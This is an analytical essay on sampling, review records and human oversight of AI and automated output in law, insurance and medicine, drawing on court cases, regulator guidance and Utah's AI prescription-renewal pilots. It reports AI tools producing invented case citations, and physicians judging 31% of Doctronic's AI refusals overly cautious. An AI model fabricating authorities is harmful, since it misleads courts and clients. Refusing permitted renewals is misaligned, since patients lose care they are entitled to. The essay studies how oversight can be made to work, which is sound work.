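Lawyers have relied on samples for years in technology-assisted review (TAR). Each side in a lawsuit may have to give the other the relevant documents it holds, and a large company may have millions of emails. Lawyers mark some of the documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those decisions to classify the rest.

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave what appears to be the first judicial approval of the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012). Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and there were about three million emails to search. The plan had four main steps:

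1. Senior lawyers mark a random sample of 2,399 emails, along with others they find by keyword and by judgement, to train the software.
2. The software gives every email a relevance score from 0 to 100.
3. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers check at least 500 more documents to see whether the software is still turning up new relevant ones.
4. The lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software has discarded, to see whether it missed anything important.

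The sample size of 2,399 gives a margin of error of two percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

Lawyers judge how well the software did by its recall, the share of the relevant documents that it found, and its precision, the share of the documents it selected that are relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyse a test that shows how lawyers estimate these rates. The law firm Redgrave ran a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation, and an expert read a random sample of 1,000. The expert judged 73 of them relevant, and the tool had selected 64 of those, so its estimated recall was 88%. Because the estimate depends on only 73 documents, the plausible range is wide, from 78% to 94%. Precision was 29%, so most of what the tool selected was irrelevant.

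These figures depend on the expert's idea of relevance. A team of junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. When Cormack and Grossman gave that team the final say over the tool's selections, recall fell from 88% to 59.5%. By the expert's standard, the team's review made the process miss more relevant documents, though it may also have removed many irrelevant ones. The expert could also be wrong. In earlier research, one specialist judged the same documents twice. Of those he marked relevant at least once, he marked only 60% to 81% relevant both times.

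### Why somebody has to read the discards

Reading the documents that the software selected can show how many are irrelevant, but not how many relevant ones it left behind. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two collections whose selected documents are identical. The discarded documents are all irrelevant in one collection and all relevant in the other. Someone who reads only the selected documents sees the same thing in both cases, so they cannot calculate which collection they have.

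The same argument applies to the audit tool that selected 60 of a client's 1,000 contracts. Testing those 60 cannot show how many of the other 940 are risky. But if the auditor also opened 60 of the 940 at random and found nothing risky, she could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 45 of the 940 were risky.

Software can have a low error rate among the documents it discards and still miss a large share of the relevant ones. Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection of a million are relevant, and a sample shows that the software missed no more than 5,000. The missed documents are at most 0.5% of the collection, but they could be half of the documents the other side was entitled to see. In the MSL case, if the software had discarded nearly all of the three million emails, it could have missed as many as about 3,700 relevant ones even if the final sample had contained none.

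Repeated sampling can also mislead lawyers. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe a common practice called "accept on zero". The team samples the discards and stops if it finds nothing relevant. Otherwise, it trains the software further and samples again. This makes the team more likely to stop because of a lucky sample. If 1% of the discards were relevant throughout, a single sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of being clean, but a team that drew up to ten such samples would have a 40% chance of getting a clean one.

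### Why courts accepted it

Peck gave five reasons for approving TAR: the parties had agreed to it, there were over three million emails, it was better than the alternatives, it was cost-effective, and MSL's process was transparent. MSL had promised to show the plaintiffs all the non-privileged documents it used to train and test the software, including the irrelevant ones.

The alternatives could miss most of the relevant documents. Peck cited a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but had found 20% on average. He also noted that the rules of civil procedure "do not require perfection", and that no lawyer could honestly certify that a search of three million emails was complete.

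MSL had proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to approve that limit before anyone knew which documents it would leave out.

English courts followed with *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016), which concerned how a company should search about 3.1 million files. The rules required a "reasonable search". Reading every file would have cost at least several million pounds, while estimates for the software ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000 plus monthly hosting. The claims were worth tens of millions of pounds. The parties had agreed to use the software, and their plan included blind checks, in which a person judges sampled documents without seeing the software's decision.

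Agreement between the parties helped in both cases, but courts have not always required it. The Irish High Court approved TAR in 2015 over one side's objection, provided the process was transparent enough. That year, an American court called it "black letter law" that a party could use TAR if it wanted to, according to HSF Kramer's *Use of predictive coding for e-disclosure endorsed by English High Court* (2016).

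### Why Williams thinks the method does not carry over

Williams attributes the good evidence on TAR to three features of the task. The software classifies a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. He argues that generated documents differ in each respect:

- Checking some of them takes as much work as writing them again.
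- Each is unique, so there are no repeated trials with stable right answers from which to calculate a rate.
- The standard is not always a rate, because one invented citation in a filed brief is a failure whatever the average.

The time each check takes is the weakest objection to sampling. Reading an email in a technology-assisted review (TAR) sample takes as long as reading it in a full manual review, and sampling saves money only because the lawyers read so few. If checking a generated letter took as long as writing it, checking 300 out of 20,000 would still take only 1.5% of the time needed to write them all. The time per check becomes decisive when there is only one document, as with the lawyer's brief, or when nobody can say what the right answer is.

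Whether a firm can compare one brief with another depends on what the checker counts. Each brief makes a different argument, so a firm can't learn much about the next argument from the last one. But every brief contains quotations, and each either matches the published judgment or doesn't, so a firm can estimate an error rate for quotations across hundreds of briefs. That rate doesn't apply to whole briefs.

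His point about the standard is the hardest to answer, because knowing the exact error rate doesn't excuse a wrong quotation in a particular brief.

### Standard letters and coded records

Sampling is more promising when an AI tool produces large numbers of similar items. Suppose a council uses one to write 20,000 letters telling residents how much their local tax bill will be reduced. Once the tool has written them, the letters are a fixed set, and a clerk can check each one in the same way, using the resident's file to confirm the name, amount and appeal deadline. Each letter takes a few minutes.

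If 300 randomly chosen letters are all correct, the council can be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the 20,000 letters, or 200, are wrong. The council might accept clumsy sentences in that many letters, but wrong amounts could leave some households unable to pay a bill they weren't expecting. It would do better to have ordinary software compare every amount with the benefit records, and to use the sample for what software can't easily check, such as whether the explanation makes sense.

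Coded records can also be checked by sampling. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) used a language model to extract records from companies' financial disclosures and had another AI model judge samples of them without knowing which group each record came from. It separately checked whether the extraction tool had missed anything when it returned no record, because the precision of the returned records doesn't measure omissions. An organisation that samples only completed records would overlook those omissions.

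The same work shows a risk of using AI to check the sample. Two models may agree only because they share a mistake, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they are dependable. On 100 test items, two AI judges gave the same answer 86 times, and two human readers did so 83 times. On six of the 86 items where the AI judges agreed, both human readers had agreed on a different answer.

### What the SRA says about sampling people's work

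Solicitors already sample the work of people they supervise. The SRA accepts that a supervisor may see only a small sample when work is broadly low-risk and standardised. The sample should include work the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at. A junior usually asks about the cases she finds difficult, so a supervisor who sees only those will miss the mistakes she doesn't know she is making. In the SRA's example of the outdated lease template, the partner looked at current work only when a paralegal brought her a tricky question.

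In another of its fictional cases, 12 paralegals at a claims firm followed a set process, and some ignored information that defendants had sent them. After the SRA investigated, the firm required supervisors to pick several live files at random from each paralegal every month. But if a firm with a large volume of high-risk cases says it can check only a small sample, the SRA says it needs more supervisors.

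Much of this applies to AI. A firm should choose items at random, including those the tool did not flag as uncertain, because a language model's stated confidence doesn't reliably match its accuracy, according to research that Williams cites. The equivalent of sampling each paralegal separately is to sample each type of document and each version of the tool separately.

The SRA's "small sample" is harder to apply to AI because the SRA doesn't say how many items to check. If a supervisor checks ten letters and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 26%. A supervisor also knows the junior whose work they are checking, but with a new AI tool the firm may have little evidence besides the sample. The firm therefore needs a larger sample until it has tested the tool properly.

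How quickly a small sample reveals a problem depends on how common the problem is. If an outdated template makes every letter wrong, a supervisor who compares one letter with the lease will find it. But suppose the tool gets one letter in 100 wrong, the firm sends 1,000 letters a month, and a supervisor checks 10 of them. She has about a 10% chance of finding a mistake in any month and about a 70% chance over a year, during which the firm sends about 120 wrong letters.

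### Work judged by a rate and work where one error is a breach

A rate standard allows errors if they are rare enough, while a single-error standard allows none. Checking a sample can show that work meets a rate standard. If the sample contains an error, it also shows that the work fails a single-error standard. But a sample without errors can't show that the work meets a single-error standard, because the unchecked items may contain errors.

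The standard depends on how people use the output, so the same kind of output can fall under both.

| Output | Where a rate may be enough | Where one error matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails sorted for disclosure | Missing some relevant emails after a reasonable search | Giving the other side a privileged email |
| Coded hospital records | Counting how many patients have diabetes | Deciding which drug to give one patient |
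| Standard letters | Clear and polite wording | The amount owed or the deadline for an appeal |
| Case citations | A lawyer's private list of research ideas | A brief filed in court |

In medical research, a sample can be enough to estimate how often harm occurs. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a Swedish study whose researchers expected about 5% of hospital admissions to involve preventable harm. They calculated that 2,000 admissions would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. This estimate helps a health service decide where to spend money, but a doctor can't use it to find out whether a particular patient has been harmed.

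Even under a rate standard, some errors matter more than others. Peck declined to set in advance how many relevant emails the final sample of discards could contain. Several that added nothing to the case might not matter, but one highly relevant ("hot") document might require the lawyers to retrain the software or search another way. A firm that samples AI output should therefore record the number of errors and how serious each one is.

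The lawyer's brief falls under the single-error standard, so she still has to open all 30 judgments. Sampling is more useful to the partner who oversees the tool across the firm. Each month, the partner can recheck 10 randomly chosen citations that the lawyers have already reviewed, to find out whether their checking has deteriorated. If 5% of citations were still faulty after review, the partner would have a 40% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 79% chance within three months.

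## Proof of review and responsibility for missed errors

A partner who rechecks 10 citations a month learns something about how well her colleagues check. Most of the records a firm keeps are weaker evidence of this. They include a signature on each brief, a log entry for each approval, and perhaps a figure for how often reviewers approve the tool's drafts.

Clients, courts and regulators may want to know whether anyone reviewed the work and whether the review caught the errors. Evidence that a review happened is much easier to produce than evidence that it worked. For example, a time record can show that a lawyer spent an afternoon checking 30 authorities, even if the lawyer missed the bad one.

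### What a signature proves

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, both sides cited invented cases. The *Sanctions Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lists six citations, across three filings, that the court could not find. Two lawyers had signed each filing, but nobody had verified the authorities it cited.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner at a Texas firm that had recently bought an AI research tool and adopted a policy requiring its lawyers to verify the tool's output independently. She had also attended training that covered AI. This was her only Mississippi case, and she told the court that the tool was built for the states where her firm usually worked. She used it anyway and cited four invented cases to the court without checking them.

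The firm's verification policy counted against the lawyer, though it was no evidence that anyone had checked a brief. Judge Sharion Aycock found that the lawyer had deliberately disregarded the policy, and treated this as bad faith. When a firm doesn't follow its own written verification policy, the policy is still a record of what its lawyers knew they should do.

Each lead lawyer came from another state and needed a Mississippi lawyer to sponsor them and sign the filings too. One local lawyer discussed the drafts with her colleague but never checked the citations. The other had previously let his colleague add his signature to filings he hadn't read, and he didn't know she was submitting these ones. Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp".

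A signature shows who will answer for a document, which is mainly what a court wants from it. It is poor evidence of how the signer reviewed the document, because it looks the same whether she checked it for ten hours or never saw it. Even someone who reads a document carefully and signs it honestly may not have verified its contents. In *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), a lawyer with no experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal to help draft a brief. He said he read the draft, finalised it and filed it, but it cited authorities that didn't exist.

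Courts can expand what people certify when they sign a filing. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a Florida court filing now represents that its authorities exist and are accurately cited. This makes it easier to punish a signer who didn't check the authorities, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the signer checked them.

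A good result is also weak evidence of a good review. The city's lawyer noted that the legal points in her filings were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting another judge who had called the same defence a "stroke of pure luck".

### Review time and the Cigna denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied claims. A program called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the test or treatment wasn't on the list, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 denials took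 about 10 seconds.

PxDx is more than a decade old and far simpler than a language model, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves a machine's output. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours. The doctors signed in batches, so they may not have looked at each claim for even a second.

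Cigna disputes the account, calling the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them and said it created the system to speed up payment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

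Patients in California sued Cigna in 2023 over its use of an algorithm to deny health claims. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the algorithm. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument because, in his view, the plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed and dismissed others. At that stage, he had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible.

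The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. Drozd's ruling therefore doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked, but it suggests that a company can't fulfil a promise of human judgement just by having someone click a button. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act take a similar position. Bauer reports that under these guidelines, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

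A very short review time can show that a proper check was impossible. A long one is much weaker evidence that the check was done, since a lawyer whose log records five hours on 30 authorities may have read them all or may have left the file open during a meeting. A firm can estimate the shortest time a particular check could take and ask about any review that was faster, but reviewers who know the threshold can simply wait for it to pass before approving the work.

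Managers can also use time records in ways that make reviews worse. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who opened the files would have looked slow.

A low number of complaints would not have shown that the denials were sound. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If patients with a good case appealed at that rate, the company would hear about one wrong denial in 20. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and van Terheyden won only when an outside reviewer looked at his records, seven months after the test.

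### Version history and the wrong draft in JMOR

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal asked a lawyer why it shouldn't sanction him for a petition full of false citations. He replied that AI software does his research and writes a first draft, and that he then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done this for the petition and removed the false citations, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft by mistake. He attached what he said was the corrected petition.

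The court held that filing the wrong draft didn't excuse the lawyer's failure to verify its citations, and referred him to the Florida Bar. It said only that he had "allegedly" made the corrections. A version history, which records when each version was saved and by whom, might have shown whether the corrected petition existed before the court complained.

It might also have prevented the mistake. Hopkins uses the case to argue that an approval should apply to one specific version, so that any later change is visible. When a lawyer approves a brief, the firm could record its hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. If anyone changes even one word afterwards, the filed document's hash won't match the recorded one.

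The petition would have failed even with a perfect version history, because the lawyer was asking the court to review an order that it had no jurisdiction to review at that stage. That point had been settled since at least 1979. The court listed several decisions establishing it, and the corrected draft cited none of the controlling law. Even if his account is entirely true, he checked every citation in the draft but missed the authorities that defeated his argument. He promised to confirm in future that he was filing the right draft, but that check would not catch missing authorities.

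The number of edits in a version history can also be a misleading measure of a review. A partner who rewrites 20 sentences for style leaves more edits than one who opens all 30 judgments and finds nothing to correct. Explaining the reason for each change helps a little, and the SRA passes on a suggestion from firms that supervisors do this when they use tracked changes to give feedback.

### Correction rates and written reasons

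A firm can count how often its reviewers correct the AI tool's output. Leaving false alarms aside, this correction rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate. An accurate tool with careful reviewers can therefore have the same correction rate as an error-prone tool whose reviewers miss most of its errors.

| Tool's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Correction rate | Items still wrong after review |
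| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

A firm that knows only that its reviewer's correction rate is 2% can't tell whether it has a good tool and a careful reviewer or a terrible tool and an idle reviewer. False alarms make the rate even harder to interpret, because a reviewer who catches no errors but wrongly changes 2% of the sound items will also have a correction rate of about 2%.

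Changes in the correction rate over time are just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 4% to 1% after an update, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have started to trust it. The firm can distinguish these explanations only if it also measures the tool's errors independently, for example by testing it on old briefs with known answers. The correction rate also becomes less informative as the tool improves. If the tool makes one error in 1,000 items, a perfect reviewer and one who has stopped reading will both approve nearly everything. Bauer argues that a person's capacity to override a system also decays "precisely when the system is good".

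Written reasons are more informative if they include something the reviewer could learn only from the source. A note such as "Paragraph 34 states the rule, but only for tenants" suggests that somebody opened the judgment, whereas a reviewer could write "Checked, fine" beside any citation without opening the source. A colleague can also confirm the note about paragraph 34 in a minute.

Cigna's first letter to van Terheyden refused to pay for a blood test, saying only that it was not "medically necessary", which gave him nothing to examine. The letter refusing his appeal gave a reason, that his records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency. His doctor had used the blood test to document the deficiency, so anyone who read the letter could see that the reasoning was circular.

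Reasons have become easier to fake now that a language model can write 30 plausible ones, with paragraph numbers, in a few seconds. A firm that requires a reason for every citation may get reasons written by the same tool that drafted the brief. The firm would have to check some of them against the judgments before treating them as evidence of review.

### Testing whether a review works

These records are all by-products of the review, and none of them measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. Hopkins says he would want to know whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions. The most direct way to find out is to plant such failures in the material they review.

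Suppose a firm puts 20 false citations into drafts over a few months, without telling the reviewers which drafts, and they catch 16. Their detection rate is about 80%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The firm must keep a list of the false citations and remove any the reviewers miss, so that none reaches a court. The test also measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the firm thought to plant.

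A second reviewer provides another way to estimate how many errors were missed, without adding any to the documents. Suppose one lawyer finds 12 errors in a set of briefs. A colleague who can't see her marks checks the same briefs and finds 10, including 8 that the first lawyer also found. The first lawyer caught 8 of her colleague's 10, which suggests that she catches about 80% of errors. If her 12 errors are 80% of the total, there are about 15 in all. Together they found 14, so about one remains.

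Like the lawyer's estimate of how many cases her tool missed, this one is probably too optimistic, because both reviewers will find the obvious errors and may miss the same subtle ones. It also leaves out omissions if neither reviewer searches for missing cases.

### Penalties for unchecked AI work

Most firms learn that a review failed when someone outside the firm notices. Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI errors now lists more than 2,293 incidents, according to Williams.

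Penalties vary widely. In *Withers*, Aycock fined the city's lead lawyer $3,500, the opposing side's lead lawyer $2,500, and the two local lawyers $1,000 each. She barred both lead lawyers from appearing in her district for two years, removed all four lawyers from the case, and referred them to their disciplinary bodies. Their clients suffered too, because she had already cancelled a trial set for March and the clients had 60 days to find new lawyers.

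Appeal courts have gone further. The federal Sixth Circuit ordered lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*. The law firm Steptoe reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026. Courts can penalise clients too. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes sanctions against both the client and the lawyers in an Oregon dispute over a family winery, where the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations.

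Part of the variation comes from what lawyers do after they are caught. Aycock noted that the courts in her region have no uniform framework for these cases. She considered each lawyer's candour, acceptance of responsibility and efforts to repair the damage, and whether the conduct was part of a pattern. She then had to choose the least severe sanction that would deter others. One of the local lawyers had gone back through every citation in her client's filings and reported herself to the state bar. Aycock took this into account but still fined her.

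In England, the solicitor and barrister in *Ayinde* faced an application to make them pay wasted costs, and the court referred both to their regulators. According to the SRA's August warning notice, the judgment means that any lawyer who puts false citations before a court is likely to be referred. The notice adds that doing so may be contempt of court, and that supervisors may also be in breach if a junior's false citations reach the court without adequate review.

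The notice gives no scale of fines for AI errors. The nearest guide is the SRA's two fictional cases about supervising people. The conveyancing firm with the outdated lease template is fined £15,000, and the claims firm whose paralegals ignored information from defendants is fined £30,000. The claims firm's supervisor worked three days a week, had experience only in criminal litigation, and discussed cases only when a paralegal asked him a question. He could see the list of every file, so a record of his access rights would have made it look as if he was overseeing the work.

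These figures are illustrative and don't predict what an English firm would pay for an AI error. In the SRA's examples, the tribunal fines the firm for a supervision system that didn't work, whereas Aycock fined the people who signed. The SRA can also act on a serious failure of supervision that hasn't directly harmed a client, so it could in principle discipline a firm whose lawyers skim AI drafts even if no invented case has reached a judge. An American court that polices its own filings will usually learn of the problem only after an invented case has been filed.

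### Whether oversight duties blame the wrong person

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. That person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the plant's operators and the plane's pilots received much of the blame.

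In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they require people to do things that, on the evidence, people can't do reliably, such as recognising when an algorithm's advice is wrong. An agency can then buy a flawed tool, defend it by pointing to the caseworker who oversees it, and hold her responsible when it harms someone, even though her oversight doesn't make the tool safer. Green would require the agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the tool.

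The experiments with planted errors support Green's premise, at least for judgements that a reviewer can't look up. Williams finds a similar problem in New York, where rules give the job of evaluating AI to the people least able to do it. The model rule also binds people without lawyers in any court that adopts it. Low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, so a chatbot may be the only help available to them.

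Having to answer for mistakes gives a lawyer a reason to check a brief, but the penalty may be too small to justify the hours checking takes, especially since much of the benefit goes to the client, the opponent and the court. Suppose that skipping the check saves her five hours worth $300 each, and that there is a one in ten chance of somebody catching a bad citation. The penalty would have to be more than $15,000 for the expected loss to exceed the $1,500 she saves. The fines in *Withers* are well below that, although a two-year bar, a disciplinary referral and the publicity probably harmed those lawyers far more than the fines did.

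The threat of punishment doesn't always work. The lawyer on the other side of *Withers* apologised to Aycock at a hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited invented authorities, and again admitted that she hadn't verified the AI's output. One lawyer's case doesn't show how often the threat fails, because nobody can count the lawyers who read about such cases and then opened the judgments they cited. The growing number of incidents doesn't show this either, because many more people now use AI to write filings.

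Blame seems fair when the person could have caught the error with the time, information and authority she had. The lawyers in *Withers* clearly could have, since looking up six citations takes minutes and any of them could have refused to sign. The lawyer in *JMOR* also could have, since any competent search would have found the missed law.

The Cigna doctors are harder to judge. According to ProPublica, the system showed them no patient records. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken her 5,000 hours, and a month has fewer than 750. She couldn't have reviewed them all properly, though she could have refused to sign. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each claim by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. Whether to hire them was up to Cigna, which the patients are suing.

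The SRA expects solicitors to consider this before they accept the role. In another of its examples, a solicitor three years into practice asks how to supervise an unqualified colleague with 20 years' experience. The SRA answers that the responsibility is hers and can't pass to the colleague, and that she should consider whether she can take it on. A partner can refuse an AI tool on those terms, but a junior lawyer or a salaried doctor may find it much harder to do so.

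A firm can hold the lawyer responsible for her 30 authorities and still be responsible itself for giving her the five hours to check them. A recent sanction addressed both the lawyer and her firm. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine imposed no fine on a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations, but ordered her to take a course on generative AI and to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a recurrence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

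## Writing oversight down as a procedure

The Maine lawyer whom a judge ordered to create "clear procedures" has to decide what to put in them. A useful test of a written procedure is whether two strangers following it would check the same AI-drafted brief in the same way. Much of the guidance is too general to pass this test. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, for example, advises organisations to set escalation paths, train staff and document their oversight requirements for each AI system. A firm could follow all of that advice whether its reviewers opened every judgment cited in a brief or none of them.

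For strangers to act alike, an oversight procedure has to settle nine things:

- which items to check
- the reference source for each kind of item
- how deeply to check
- how many items to check
- what competence the reviewer needs, and how much time she gets
- what result makes her reject an item or the whole output
- who decides when she can't, and what happens to the work in the meantime
- what she records
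- which events mean that the firm must test the tool or the reviewers again.

A written threshold for rejection helps the reviewer as well as the client. The EDPS points out that people may fail to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later proves correct. If the rule is to remove any quotation that doesn't match the judgment, a paralegal can remove one without defending the decision to a partner.

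Escalation shouldn't depend only on the tool's own measure of uncertainty, because that measure may miss cases the tool can't handle. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. That trigger compares two pieces of information, so it works even when the system's confidence is high.

### The two-person rule for biometric identification

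Suppose a stadium's face recognition system matches a man at the gate to a list of banned fans. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, security staff may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technical association VDE, notes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could cover many of the uses where a wrong match does the most harm.

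The rule is much more definite than the rest of Article 14. At least two reviewers must confirm every identification before anyone acts on it, so nobody may act if they disagree.

If a procedure doesn't specify a reference source, two guards may compare the same blurred camera image of a man with the same old photograph and make the same mistake. The man's identity card would give them evidence that doesn't depend on the system.

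The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two checks are. If each guard catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false matches get past both. If the second guard misses everything the first one misses, 20% do. The second guard is more likely to repeat the first guard's mistake if her screen shows that he has already confirmed the match, and the rule doesn't say whether she may see that. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the system's operator. It also suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications may be a sufficient record, though such a log could contain only two clicks a second apart, which would be weak evidence of two separate checks.

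### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle, and Doctronic looks for a more recent prescription on Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

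The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Human review has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
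3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts give different numbers from the contract. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The contract's drug list has at least nine categories, so if Fortune meant those, doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Under the contract, 250 patients are spread over 191 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and that single total includes both vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases rather than all of them. The state can amend the plan in writing, so it may have changed, but a doctor following the contract would do a very different amount of checking from one following the press accounts.

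About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits yet. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. Utah has meanwhile expanded the programme. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports new projects in areas such as acne care, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four companies' pilots, including Doctronic's.

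In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician looked at the case. After this second review, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because the second physician saw only cases the first hadn't approved.

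These figures also come from Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient mistakenly tells the AI that her last kidney test was normal, the physician sees the same error, though her existing health record might reveal it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. The state has also begun an independent review of the results.

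The contract omits two rules that matter for moving from one phase to the next. It lists agreement between the AI and the physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum, so the pilot could in principle advance after 250 patients however often the physicians disagreed, unless the state used its power to end it. The contract also doesn't require the count to restart when the tool changes. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If the company did that partway through the 250 patients, the later results could come from a different tool than the earlier ones.

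The table compares the two rules.

| Element | Two-person rule | Doctronic contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | Each identification | The decision, medication history, drug interactions and symptom assessment |
| Reference source | Not stated | Surescripts for the current prescription, general "clinical standards" for the rest |
| Depth | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number | All | All for 1,250 patients, then 5–10% a month |
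| Reviewer | Two competent, trained people with authority | A licensed physician, with no set time |
| Rejection | No action unless both confirm | No pass mark for the tool |
| Escalation | Not stated | To a physician, by the AI, the patient or the pharmacist |
| Record | Automatic logs may be enough | Logs of the AI's decisions and monthly agreement rates |
| Retesting | Not stated | Yearly review, but nothing tied to updates |

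### Pass marks and levels of depth

A second Utah pilot does set pass marks. Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, must show that the AI agrees with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a briefing by the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both miss the first mark, though the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way.

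Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. Two officials would apply that rule the same way, but it isn't a very precise test. A tool that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of passing. The agreement rate also depends on the physicians, since one who approves everything produces 100% agreement. If the company pays the reviewers, a pass mark gives them a reason to agree. A regulator could reduce that problem by having outside physicians judge some cases without seeing the AI's decision.

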